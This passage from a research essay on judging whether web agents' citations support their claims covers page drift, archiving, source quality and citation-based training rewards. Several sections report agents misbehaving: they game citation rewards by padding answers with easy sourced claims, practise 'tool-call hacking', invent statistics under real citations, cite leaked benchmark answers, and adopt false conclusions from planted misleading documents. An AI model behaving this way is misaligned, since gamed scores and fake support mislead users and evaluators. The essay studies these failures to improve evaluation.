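| Travel | 36.9% | 56.8% |

In this example, a shopping agent would score 16 points below an agent that answers programming questions, even though their citations are equally good. The real gap would depend on which sites each agent cites most.

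Excluding the unreadable pages would remove this gap only if they supported the claims that cite them as often as the readable pages do. If an agent cites subscription journals more carefully than open blogs, its score will still be too low.

Zhang's data show the problem in a comparison of real systems. The systems that produced the ExpertQA answers took their sources from either Google search or Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. Some chose sources before writing the answer, and others afterwards.

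| System | Pairs with a readable page | Apparent drift by status code | Drift on usable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, sources chosen before writing | 46.9% | 16.5% | 5.3% |
| Google, sources chosen afterwards | 45.3% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Sphere, sources chosen before writing | 33.4% | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Sphere, sources chosen afterwards | 33.4% | 30.1% | 10.3% |

The first Sphere system seems to have twice as much drift as the first Google system when measured by status code, but the two rates are almost the same on usable pages. Each rate in the last column is based on only 6 to 26 changed pages, so the remaining differences are uncertain. But a judge that treated every unreadable page as unsupported could give neither Sphere system more than 33.4%, while the maximum for each Google system would be at least 45%.

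A source's quality can also affect whether a judge can read it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared robots.txt files from 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites excluded at least one AI program, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A judge that obeys robots.txt could therefore check citations to misinformation more easily than citations to good journalism. If a developer trained the agent on the judge's scores, and unreadable pages counted as failures, the agent could learn to prefer the less reliable sites.

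This bias is probably smaller for a judge that ignores robots.txt and requests every page. When the researchers requested pages under the names of two Anthropic programs, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both. The pattern also depends on the fetching program, since in the crawl by Seo and colleagues news sites were the easiest to read and forums the hardest.

Similar overall rates of unreadable pages can hide such differences. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the medical pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with ordinary search results. It left out 11.7% of the cited pages and 14.0% of the search results because its program could not read them. It notes that sites blocking automated access are underrepresented in both groups. Listing each system's unread pages by kind of site would show whether the missing evidence was comparable.

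## Saving pages as they stood when the answer was written

Even when a judge successfully fetches a cited page, the page may have changed since the agent read it. Suppose an agent finds a wardrobe at $249 on Monday, reports that price and links to the product page. By Wednesday, the shop has raised the price to $299, so the judge opens the link and rejects the claim. This is a false rejection, because the page supported the claim when the agent wrote it.

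A later edit can also hide a mistake. If the page showed $299 on Monday and the agent misreported it as $249, and the price then dropped to $249 on Tuesday, the judge would accept a claim that the page did not support when the user received it. By accident, this should happen less often than an edit making a correct claim look wrong, because any price change does that, while only a change to exactly $249 makes this wrong claim look correct. But people can also edit a page because someone has cited it. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) gives the example of ssnat.com, a site cited in a 2011 US Supreme Court case, which later held only a message about the court's opinion and how short-lived online information is.

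A snapshot is a copy of a page saved at a known time, and one saved during the agent's visit prevents both errors. Without one, the risk of error grows with the delay between the visit and the check. If a price changes at random, on average λ times a day, the chance of at least one change within *d* days is 1 − e^(−λ*d*). For a price that changes about once every 30 days, that is 6% after two days, 21% after a week and 86% after two months.

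### How often cited pages disappear or change

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, sampled about a million pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, spread evenly over the years 2013 to 2023. It counted a page as lost only if the server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404, or gave no valid response. By October 2023, 25% of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. The recent years matter more for a benchmark. About 15% of the pages from 2022 were gone after roughly a year and a half, and 8% of those from 2023 after roughly half a year. The study did not look for changed content, so a product page with a new price counted as intact.

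*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the text of web pages cited in scientific papers had changed since publication. The researchers started with about 1.06 million links in papers from 1997 to 2012, excluding links to other papers. For 241,091 of these, they could compare the live page in August 2015 with a reliable archived copy from around the time of publication. The text had changed in 76% of cases, but they counted almost any difference, so a new menu item counted as much as a withdrawn finding. Under a looser rule that treated pages with similarity scores above 80 out of 100 as stable, about 60–70% of the pages cited in 2012 were stable.

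Neither rule shows whether a page still supports a claim. In the paper's example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" have a similarity of 91.8, so the looser rule would treat them as the same text. A new price on a long product page would probably lower the score even less.

Zittrain and his co-authors came closer to what a judge needs by having people look for the cited material. They collected 555 links from Supreme Court opinions, the oldest from 1996, and checked them in June 2013. Only 277, about half, still led to the cited material. Of the 353 links that returned status 200, 76 no longer led to it. The checkers labelled only five of those 76 as updated pages, while 61 redirected elsewhere or opened an error page. Most of the apparent changes were therefore failed fetches, as in Zhang's data, where only 5.8% of claims with usable pages had lost their support.

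The same study reports that more than 70% of links in three law journals no longer led to the cited material. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers sampled each status code separately and so included too many failing links. Weighting the results by how often each journal's links returned status 200 lowers the figure to about 55–62%, assuming none of the failing links still led to the material.

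Most pages change little over a few days. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) saved pages that three AI search products cited in answers to shopping questions on nine consecutive days. He compared the pages' checksums (short codes computed from a page's text that change when the text does) and describes the pages as "largely stable". The check did not cover PDFs or sites that blocked his program. An older study cited by Jones and colleagues found that 98% of a typical page's elements remained after a day, 95% after a week, and only 63% after five weeks. A snapshot taken within a few days of the answer is therefore good evidence of what most of a page's text said at the time, but weaker evidence of its prices.

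### How *Mind2Web 2* saves pages

*Mind2Web 2* saves the cited pages after the agents have answered and before its judge runs. A script collects the links from all the answers to a task. It opens each distinct link with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and saves the page's text and a screenshot. It handles PDFs separately. The judge reads these copies instead of the live web, so the researchers can correct a rubric and rerun it on the same evidence.

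The paper overstates how closely the copies reflect "the exact state of online sources at the time answers are generated", because the script can collect links only from finished answers. An agent may open a product page early in its run and finish many minutes later. The researchers then copied most answers by hand from the agents' websites, over about three months, and saved the pages after that. They do not report how long the delay was.

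Sharing one copy of each page between agents can cause a further error. If one agent visits a shop's page before a price change and another visits after it, both can report the price accurately, but the judge will reject one of their answers. The released code saves pages for one agent at a time, which reduces this risk if developers run it promptly.

Bot checks and login walls also prevent the script from saving some pages properly, so people replaced those copies by hand in the original study. The *Mind2Web 2* code now includes a tool that flags suspicious copies and lets a person save those pages again through a Chrome extension.

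Replacing failed captures by hand can take many hours. Ten systems that each answer 120 test tasks three times produce 3,600 answers. If each answer cited ten pages and people had to replace 5% of the captures, at one minute per page, the job would take 30 hours. Replacement also lengthens the delay between the answer and the capture, because a person opens the page only after the first attempt has failed. The person's location, cookies or account may also change what the page shows.

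The documentation calls the saving step optional and recommends it mainly for speed. If a developer skips it, the judge loads live pages during the evaluation, so the score may depend on the day of the test.

### Other ways to keep the evidence

What a saved page shows can depend on who loads it as well as when. A shop might offer the wardrobe at $249 to members in one city and at $299 to everyone else. An agent logged in as one of those members would see $249, while a benchmark's browser loading the page at the same moment would see $299.

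| Copy | What it proves | What it can miss | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved soon after the answer, as in *Mind2Web 2* | What the benchmark's browser received at that time | Changes before the page was saved, and content that depends on the agent's login or location | The benchmark team, including anyone who replaces pages |
| Saved when the judge runs | What the judge received that day | All changes since the agent's visit, and content that depends on the agent's login or location | The benchmark team |
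| Saved from the agent's session | What the agent received, including personal prices | Text that the agent's tools cut off, and what other visitors saw | Whoever runs the agent |
| Saved by a public archive | What the archive's crawler received on a stated date | Pages behind logins, paywalls or bot checks, and prices for other locations | The archive |

A copy of the page saved during the agent's session is the best evidence of whether the agent reported its source accurately. Liu and colleagues show that saving copies is practical by recording search results, page content and failed requests, in their original order, for all 1,600 runs in *LongSearchEval*. Their judge still refetched the cited links, although the recorded pages might have settled some of the cases it marked unverifiable.

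However, a session copy doesn't show what the user would have found. If the agent read an outdated copy from a search engine, the session could show $249 while the public page already showed $299. A second copy, saved independently at about the same time, would reveal the difference.

Session copies also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. Liu and colleagues had full records because they ran every model in their own program. *Mind2Web 2* mostly tested commercial products through their websites, so the companies would have had to supply the pages, and they have an interest in the scores. A company could publish a checksum of each saved page with the answer. Anyone could then detect later changes to the file, but the checksum would not prove that the file was genuine when the company saved it.

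Perma.cc, the service that Zittrain and colleagues propose, avoids some of this dependence. When an author cites a page, Perma.cc saves a copy and returns a permanent link to publish alongside the original one. Libraries share custody of the copies, so the copies can outlast any single organization. A web agent could save every page it cites this way while writing its answer. The page would then have little time to change before it was saved, and independent organizations would hold the copy. But the archive would still visit without the agent's login, and some sites would block it.

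### What an archived copy can settle

An archived copy made before the answer was written can show that a cited page existed. Bowman (2025) reports in *Humming along in an old church, the Internet Archive is more relevant* that the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, had catalogued about 73,000 US government pages removed in the first six weeks of the new administration in 2025. If an agent had cited one of these pages in 2024, a judge would now find a dead link. The archived copy would show that the agent had not invented the page, and the judge could check the claim against it.

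Establishing what a page said on a particular day is harder. If the archive's last copy of the product page is from Sunday and shows $249, the shop could have changed the price before the agent's visit on Monday. A second copy from Thursday that also shows $249 makes the price on Monday fairly certain, unless there was a short sale in between. If the second copy shows $299, the price on Monday is still unknown.

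Jones and his co-authors used this method to find their reliable copies, requiring the text to be identical in the last archived copy before a paper's publication and the first one after it. About 30% of links met this condition. Some pages had clearly changed between the two copies, such as the home page of the IceCube neutrino observatory, which was linked in a paper published on 15 August 2009 and looked completely different in copies from 8 May and 27 August. A judge could use archived copies for more than 30% of links, because only the passage that supports the claim has to match.

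A missing archive copy is weak evidence that a page never existed. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the pages from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine. In the general sample of about a million pages, 27% were dead, and the archive had copies of only about half of those. Every page in this sample had existed, since Common Crawl had saved it. Rao and colleagues' rule, which counts a dead link without an archived copy as fabricated, would therefore misclassify the other half of the dead pages.

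The sample came from Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine has since added recent Common Crawl data, so its coverage of ordinary pages may be even worse. The Internet Archive lists login walls, paywalls, bot blocking, heavy use of scripts and late discovery among the reasons it misses pages. Many of these also stop a judge from reading a page, so the archive is least likely to have the pages that the judge can't read live.

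The judge must also distinguish a missing copy from a failed lookup. According to the Internet Archive, the Wayback Machine's defences against abusive bots sometimes block real people by mistake. They could also block a judge that sends thousands of requests.

### Rechecking a score a year later

Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that links which worked during their evaluation may later disappear, and that the pages may change. This can greatly affect a strict score. Suppose a perfect answer to the furniture request relies on five product pages, and each has a 90% chance of still supporting its claims after a year. If the pages change independently, the chance that all five still do is 59%. The unchanged answer's expected success rate would therefore fall from 100% to 59%, while its expected partial completion would fall from 1 to 0.9.

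Running the agent again would not solve this problem, because it would probably cite different sources, and the check would then test a new answer instead of the original. Sielinski repeatedly gave the same questions to three AI search products and compared the websites they cited. In a typical pair of responses to the same question, only 29–50% of the websites cited in either response appeared in both, depending on the product and topic.

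To let others recheck its scores, a benchmark should publish:

- every answer in full, with the agent's version and the time it finished
- the text and screenshots that the judge received, with each page's address, the time and location of the capture, and the browser used
- a list of the pages that people replaced and those that nobody could save
- the rubrics, code, instructions and exact model behind the judge
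- the judge's verdict and reasoning for each claim

The individual verdicts are important because people could still compare them with the saved pages if the judge's model is no longer available a year later.

The public *Mind2Web 2* dataset consists of fewer than 1,000 rows of text. To recheck the 2025 scores, an outsider would also need the original answers and the saved pages. Saved pages have been published before, in the earlier *Mind2Web* dataset, which includes the HTML and images of the pages visited during each of its more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites.

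Saving only the cited pages also takes much less space than copying whole sites for agents to search. One benchmark's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB (Ishmam and Marino, 2026, *TIMEWARP*). Copyright or personal information may prevent a team from publishing some pages in full. In those cases, the team could publish a checksum and the short passage that the judge relied on, and let an independent reviewer inspect the complete copy.

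## What a supported citation does not prove

A claim can be false even when the page cited for it supports it. The page may be wrong, or the agent may have ignored better pages that contradict it. Even perfect copies of the cited pages and a judge that never misread them would not solve these problems, because the judge would still only compare claims with the pages cited for them.

Support is still worth measuring because it lets users check a statement for themselves, but such checks help with some of the problems below more than others.

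### Pages that are wrong

If a shop's page describes a veneered wardrobe as solid oak, an agent that repeats the description makes a supported but false claim. *Mind2Web 2* would accept it, because it assumes that cited pages are credible. Citing more shops may not help, because they could all have copied the description from the same faulty catalogue.

Evaluators cannot rely on agents to choose good sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, Gemini Deep Research, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with documents written to support false conclusions. The documents varied in style and apparent authority. Language models consistently recognized them as misleading when asked to check them, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions during long research. How often they did so depended partly on a document's style and apparent authority,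 and adding more documents after the first made little difference. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A report that adopted one of these conclusions and cited the document would pass a support check.

*DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark built around misleading evidence, found that agents do not consistently consult the underlying records when an attractive direct answer is available. Support checks may favour the worse source in such cases. A judge can easily match a claim to an outdated summary that states the same wrong total, but would have to add up the figures in a spreadsheet to confirm the right one.

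*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined four search engines that write answers and found that about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. These pages can be accurate, but they may repeat other pages without adding independent evidence.

### Scoring the quality of sources

Several evaluations therefore score the sources as well. The simplest method is to rate whole websites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover about 8,000 domains, and calculated what share of each assistant's sources were credible. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it gives every page on a site the same rating and leaves out unrated sites. An assistant that cites a few reputable newspapers and many unrated blogs could score well.

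*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates individual pages instead. It scores 3,996 sources cited by language models and search tools on eight measures, including factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. A low freshness score could alert the user to an old price on a shop's page, which would pass a support check. Jin and colleagues calibrated a language model against human labels to do the scoring, and its scores closely matched those of experts. But without information about whether the wardrobe is solid oak, an evaluator will have trouble scoring the page's accuracy.

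*DEER* scores a report's sources as a group, using measures such as their number, reliability and diversity. Of the five deep research systems that Han and colleagues tested, OpenAI's ranked first for information integrity, with 6.97 out of 10, but third for having enough evidence, with 6.89. These systems often relied on too few sources, which a citation accuracy score would not show.

These scores help readers decide how far to trust a supported claim, but they do not establish that it is true, because a personal blog can be right where a reputable page is wrong.

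### Evidence that the answer leaves out

When an agent cited one page that gave the year as 2016 and another that gave 2017, *Mind2Web 2* accepted 2016, but the citations showed the conflict. If the agent had cited only the first page, neither the user nor the judge would have known that the sources disagreed.

Selective citation matters more on disputed questions, where an agent can find real pages to support either side. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public deep research systems in August 2025 and found that between 54.7% and 94.8% of their answers were one-sided, depending on the system. GPT-5's deep research mode received questions framed for and against the same position and gave a one-sided answer to each, though the cited pages could have supported every claim in both answers.

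One page is enough to verify many claims. The shop's own page settles what it charges for a wardrobe, and a different price elsewhere does not contradict it. A judge also should not fail every answer whose sources disagree, because that would punish agents for reporting the disagreement. An answer that reports 2016 from one source and 2017 from another is more useful than one that omits the second source. A rubric could reward such disclosure, but the judge would have to search beyond the cited pages to find conflicts that the agent left out.

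### Claims about the cheapest item or a complete list

A product page cannot show that a wardrobe is the cheapest in the shop, but a complete catalogue sorted by price can. An official list of prizewinners can show whether an answer left anyone out. The judge must also confirm that the list is complete, since a catalogue page may show only the first 24 products or hide those out of stock.

Without such a list, the claim is much easier to disprove than to prove. One wardrobe at $229 disproves it, but a search that finds nothing cheaper is only limited evidence for it. Suppose a cheaper wardrobe exists and each search has a 60% chance of finding it. Three independent searches would all miss it about 6% of the time. Real searches often use the same index, so they are not independent and the true risk would be higher. A judge could report how many searches it ran without finding a cheaper wardrobe,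 which is more accurate than marking the claim as proved.

### Claims that need several pages

A judge that reads one page at a time rejects well-sourced claims that depend on two pages, such as the claim that one wardrobe costs $50 less than another.

A claim can also be false even when the cited pages support every figure in it. Suppose an agent writes that a company's sales rose from two million units to three million, and cites a page for each number. If the first page gives sales in the United States and the second gives worldwide sales, the comparison is false. A judge that checks the two figures separately may pass both.

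Giving the judge all the cited pages together would address both errors, provided it also checks the whole sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing whether an agent has cited enough of the material it used. A language model first finds every passage in the agent's input that helps support a sentence. If those passages together support the sentence, the test checks again using only the passages from sources the sentence cites. If these are not enough, the verdict is "insufficient citations". In the price comparison, this would distinguish an agent that read both product pages but linked only one from an agent that invented the second price.

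### Citations that the agent added afterwards

A citation can point to a page that fully supports the claim even though the agent never relied on that page. For example, a language model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look through its search results for a page that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

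- the cited document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

A support judge tests only the second condition. The Berlin answer taken from the page and the one recalled from memory look identical, so even a careful reader cannot tell them apart.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions with five documents each. They then took a few words from a statement in its answer, added them to a document it had not cited for that statement, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, it had probably matched the words without regard to what the document said.

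The model cited 12% of the altered documents when they were random, 57% when they were relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when it had already cited them for something else. The abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the test measured how often planted words led the model to cite a document, not how many of its ordinary citations it had added afterwards.

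Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still available.

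Of the passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, 79–90% were still cited somewhere in the answer after planting. In the control, without the planted words, all of them were. Khan and Bhuyan therefore relied on a stricter measure that counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, planted words led to a citation in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%) on questions about Wikipedia and 25 of 864 (3%) on questions about other web text.

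These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63–70% of runs in which the planted statement reappeared in the answer. Even if none of the other runs had cited the altered document, the rate across all runs would still have been about 36–40%. The models and instructions also differed, so neither rate is a good estimate for current web agents.

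The model may instead have cited the altered passage because it was instructed to answer from the passages and the planted words really were there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applied. A careful judge would also reject many of the citations that moved, since the television episode does not support a claim about *The Dark Knight*. Still, the test shows that a model can choose citations by matching words, and a support judge has no reason to reject such a citation when the page does support the claim.

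An agent may decide on an answer first and then look for a page that agrees with it. This hardly matters to a user who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It matters more when the documents are hard to interpret, as in law and medicine, which is why Wallat and colleagues consider support alone insufficient there. Such an agent may also overlook evidence that its answer was wrong.

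### Comparing links with the browsing record

An agent's browsing record can show whether it opened the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues use the record of each run to remove citations to links that the system never retrieved. They also take the page text from the record instead of fetching it again, which avoids problems with paywalls and changing pages. The KNOWS benchmark, from *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), uses the list of addresses an agent visited to confirm that it went to the websites relevant to its task.

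A judge can also read the whole record. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) gives a language model the question, the record and the final answer, and has it check whether every fact in the answer has a clear basis in what the agent retrieved. This can catch invented details in sentences without links. But a fact could pass because it appears on a page that the agent read but did not cite, so the links need a separate check.

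Opening a page does not prove that the agent used it. If a claim appears in the agent's notes before the agent opens the cited page, the agent probably added the citation later. If the claim appears afterward, the order is less informative, because the agent may already have known the answer. Changing the page and rerunning the agent is a stronger test, but an outside evaluator usually cannot do this with a commercial system.

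### Tracing an error to a sub-agent

Many deep research systems divide the work among several language model agents. A searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Any of these agents could introduce a wrong citation, and a judge that sees only the report cannot determine which one did.

Hirsch and colleagues start with a faulty sentence in the report and compare it with the material the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator invented something or mishandled a citation, the search ends there. Otherwise, they repeat the check on the agent that supplied the material. They applied this method to three open systems on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*. The last column gives the share of errors in which an agent wrote something its input did not support. Most of the rest were citation errors.

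| System | Claims supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit seem to need different fixes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own notes by their internal numbers instead of citing the original sources, which a developer could fix without changing how the agent does research. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited real sources for them.

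The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator, because it stops at the first faulty agent it reaches. If a researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's mistake. In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Much of the researcher's text may also never have reached the report. People agreed with the method's label for 76% of 50 sentences, so it is more useful for finding patterns than for explaining a single error.

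Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. They instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and they replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the sources. Each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

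### Pages that contain a benchmark's answers

An agent may find a page that gives the answer to a benchmark task, such as a discussion of the benchmark or a copy of its scoring script. For example, the published *Mind2Web 2* script for the LLaVA task contains the commit's ID and date. If an agent cited a page that reproduced the script, the checks on both facts would probably pass, because the judge compares the claim with the page without checking where the page's information came from.

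When an agent cites a page that contains leaked benchmark answers, its score no longer measures how well it can do the research, even though the page could be a good source for an ordinary user. A browsing record could reveal the shortcut, for instance if the agent searched for the exact wording of the task and opened a page about the benchmark. Evaluators can also block known copies of the answers, but they would have to keep looking for new ones. Leaks matter less for tasks whose answers change, because a leaked answer eventually goes out of date.

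### When the check becomes a training reward

Suppose a developer trains an agent to increase the share of its claims that a judge accepts. An answer with ten useful claims, seven of them supported, scores 70%. The agent can raise the score to 100% by dropping the three unsupported claims, which may improve the answer. It can also raise the score to 85% by keeping the unsupported claims and adding ten obvious facts with links that support them.

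The incentive follows from the average. If an answer has *n* claims and a share *m* of them pass, adding a claim with probability *p* of passing changes the expected share to

(*nm* + *p*)/(*n* + 1).

Adding a claim raises the expected score above *m* whenever *p* is greater than *m*, even if the claim matters little. An important claim that is hard to source lowers the expected score if *p* is less than *m*.

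Wallat and colleagues give an example of what such an answer might look like, although it did not come from training with a citation reward. A user asks how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which tell the user almost nothing new, and none to "three months". If the cited pages support "novel" and "the choice", the answer has perfect citation precision but no source for the one fact the user asked for.

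Rewarding correct answers does not seem to improve citations by itself. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a relevant passage it had not cited before, after words were planted in that passage.

| Set of questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
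|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved, and the only statistically significant change was R-Search's three-percentage-point increase on RAGTruth. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points. It also gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words during training and penalizing the model when its citation follows them, but they did not test this.

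Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, did train an agent with citation rewards. They wanted to prevent "tool-call hacking", in which an agent runs searches because training rewards them but does not use the results. After each search, their agent must state whether the results helped and list the passages it used. The reward then combines three parts:

1. The agent gains a point if its statement is consistent and the listed passages exist, and loses one otherwise.
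2. The training program replaces a passage that the agent called helpful with text on another subject. If *q* is the probability of the agent answering "helpful" before the swap and *q*′ the probability afterwards, the reward is *q* − *q*′. When the agent called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards *q*′ − *q*.
3. A language model scores whether the cited evidence supports the answer and whether the answer is correct. Correctness counts for more as the agent improves.

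The second part comes close to testing whether the evidence had a causal effect, which comparing the claim with the page cannot do. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a language model judged 67.2% of the agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for a similar agent that had the same search tools but was trained only on format and correctness. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

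These results suggest that citation rewards can help an agent find correct answers. They provide little evidence about whether the rewards also encourage safe claims, because the questions have short, known answers. An agent that must name a particular person cannot improve its score by describing something easier to source.

Long reports leave much more room for this. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to write such reports, using a list of requirements for each task. It rewards the agent for opening a page that adds new support for a requirement, but not for repeating support it already has. The trained agent averaged 61.7 out of 100 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for the same model trained only on the quality of its final reports.

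Because the requirements are fixed in advance, the agent should get no reward for finding a page about the history of wardrobes if the user asked about prices, which removes one easy way to collect rewards. However, the method rewards finding useful pages and does not directly reward accurate citations in the report.

None of these experiments tested whether a citation reward makes an agent avoid important claims that are hard to source. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model with and without the reward and give both versions the same open questions. Raters who did not know which version wrote each answer could then assess how much of the question it resolved and what share of its claims had support.
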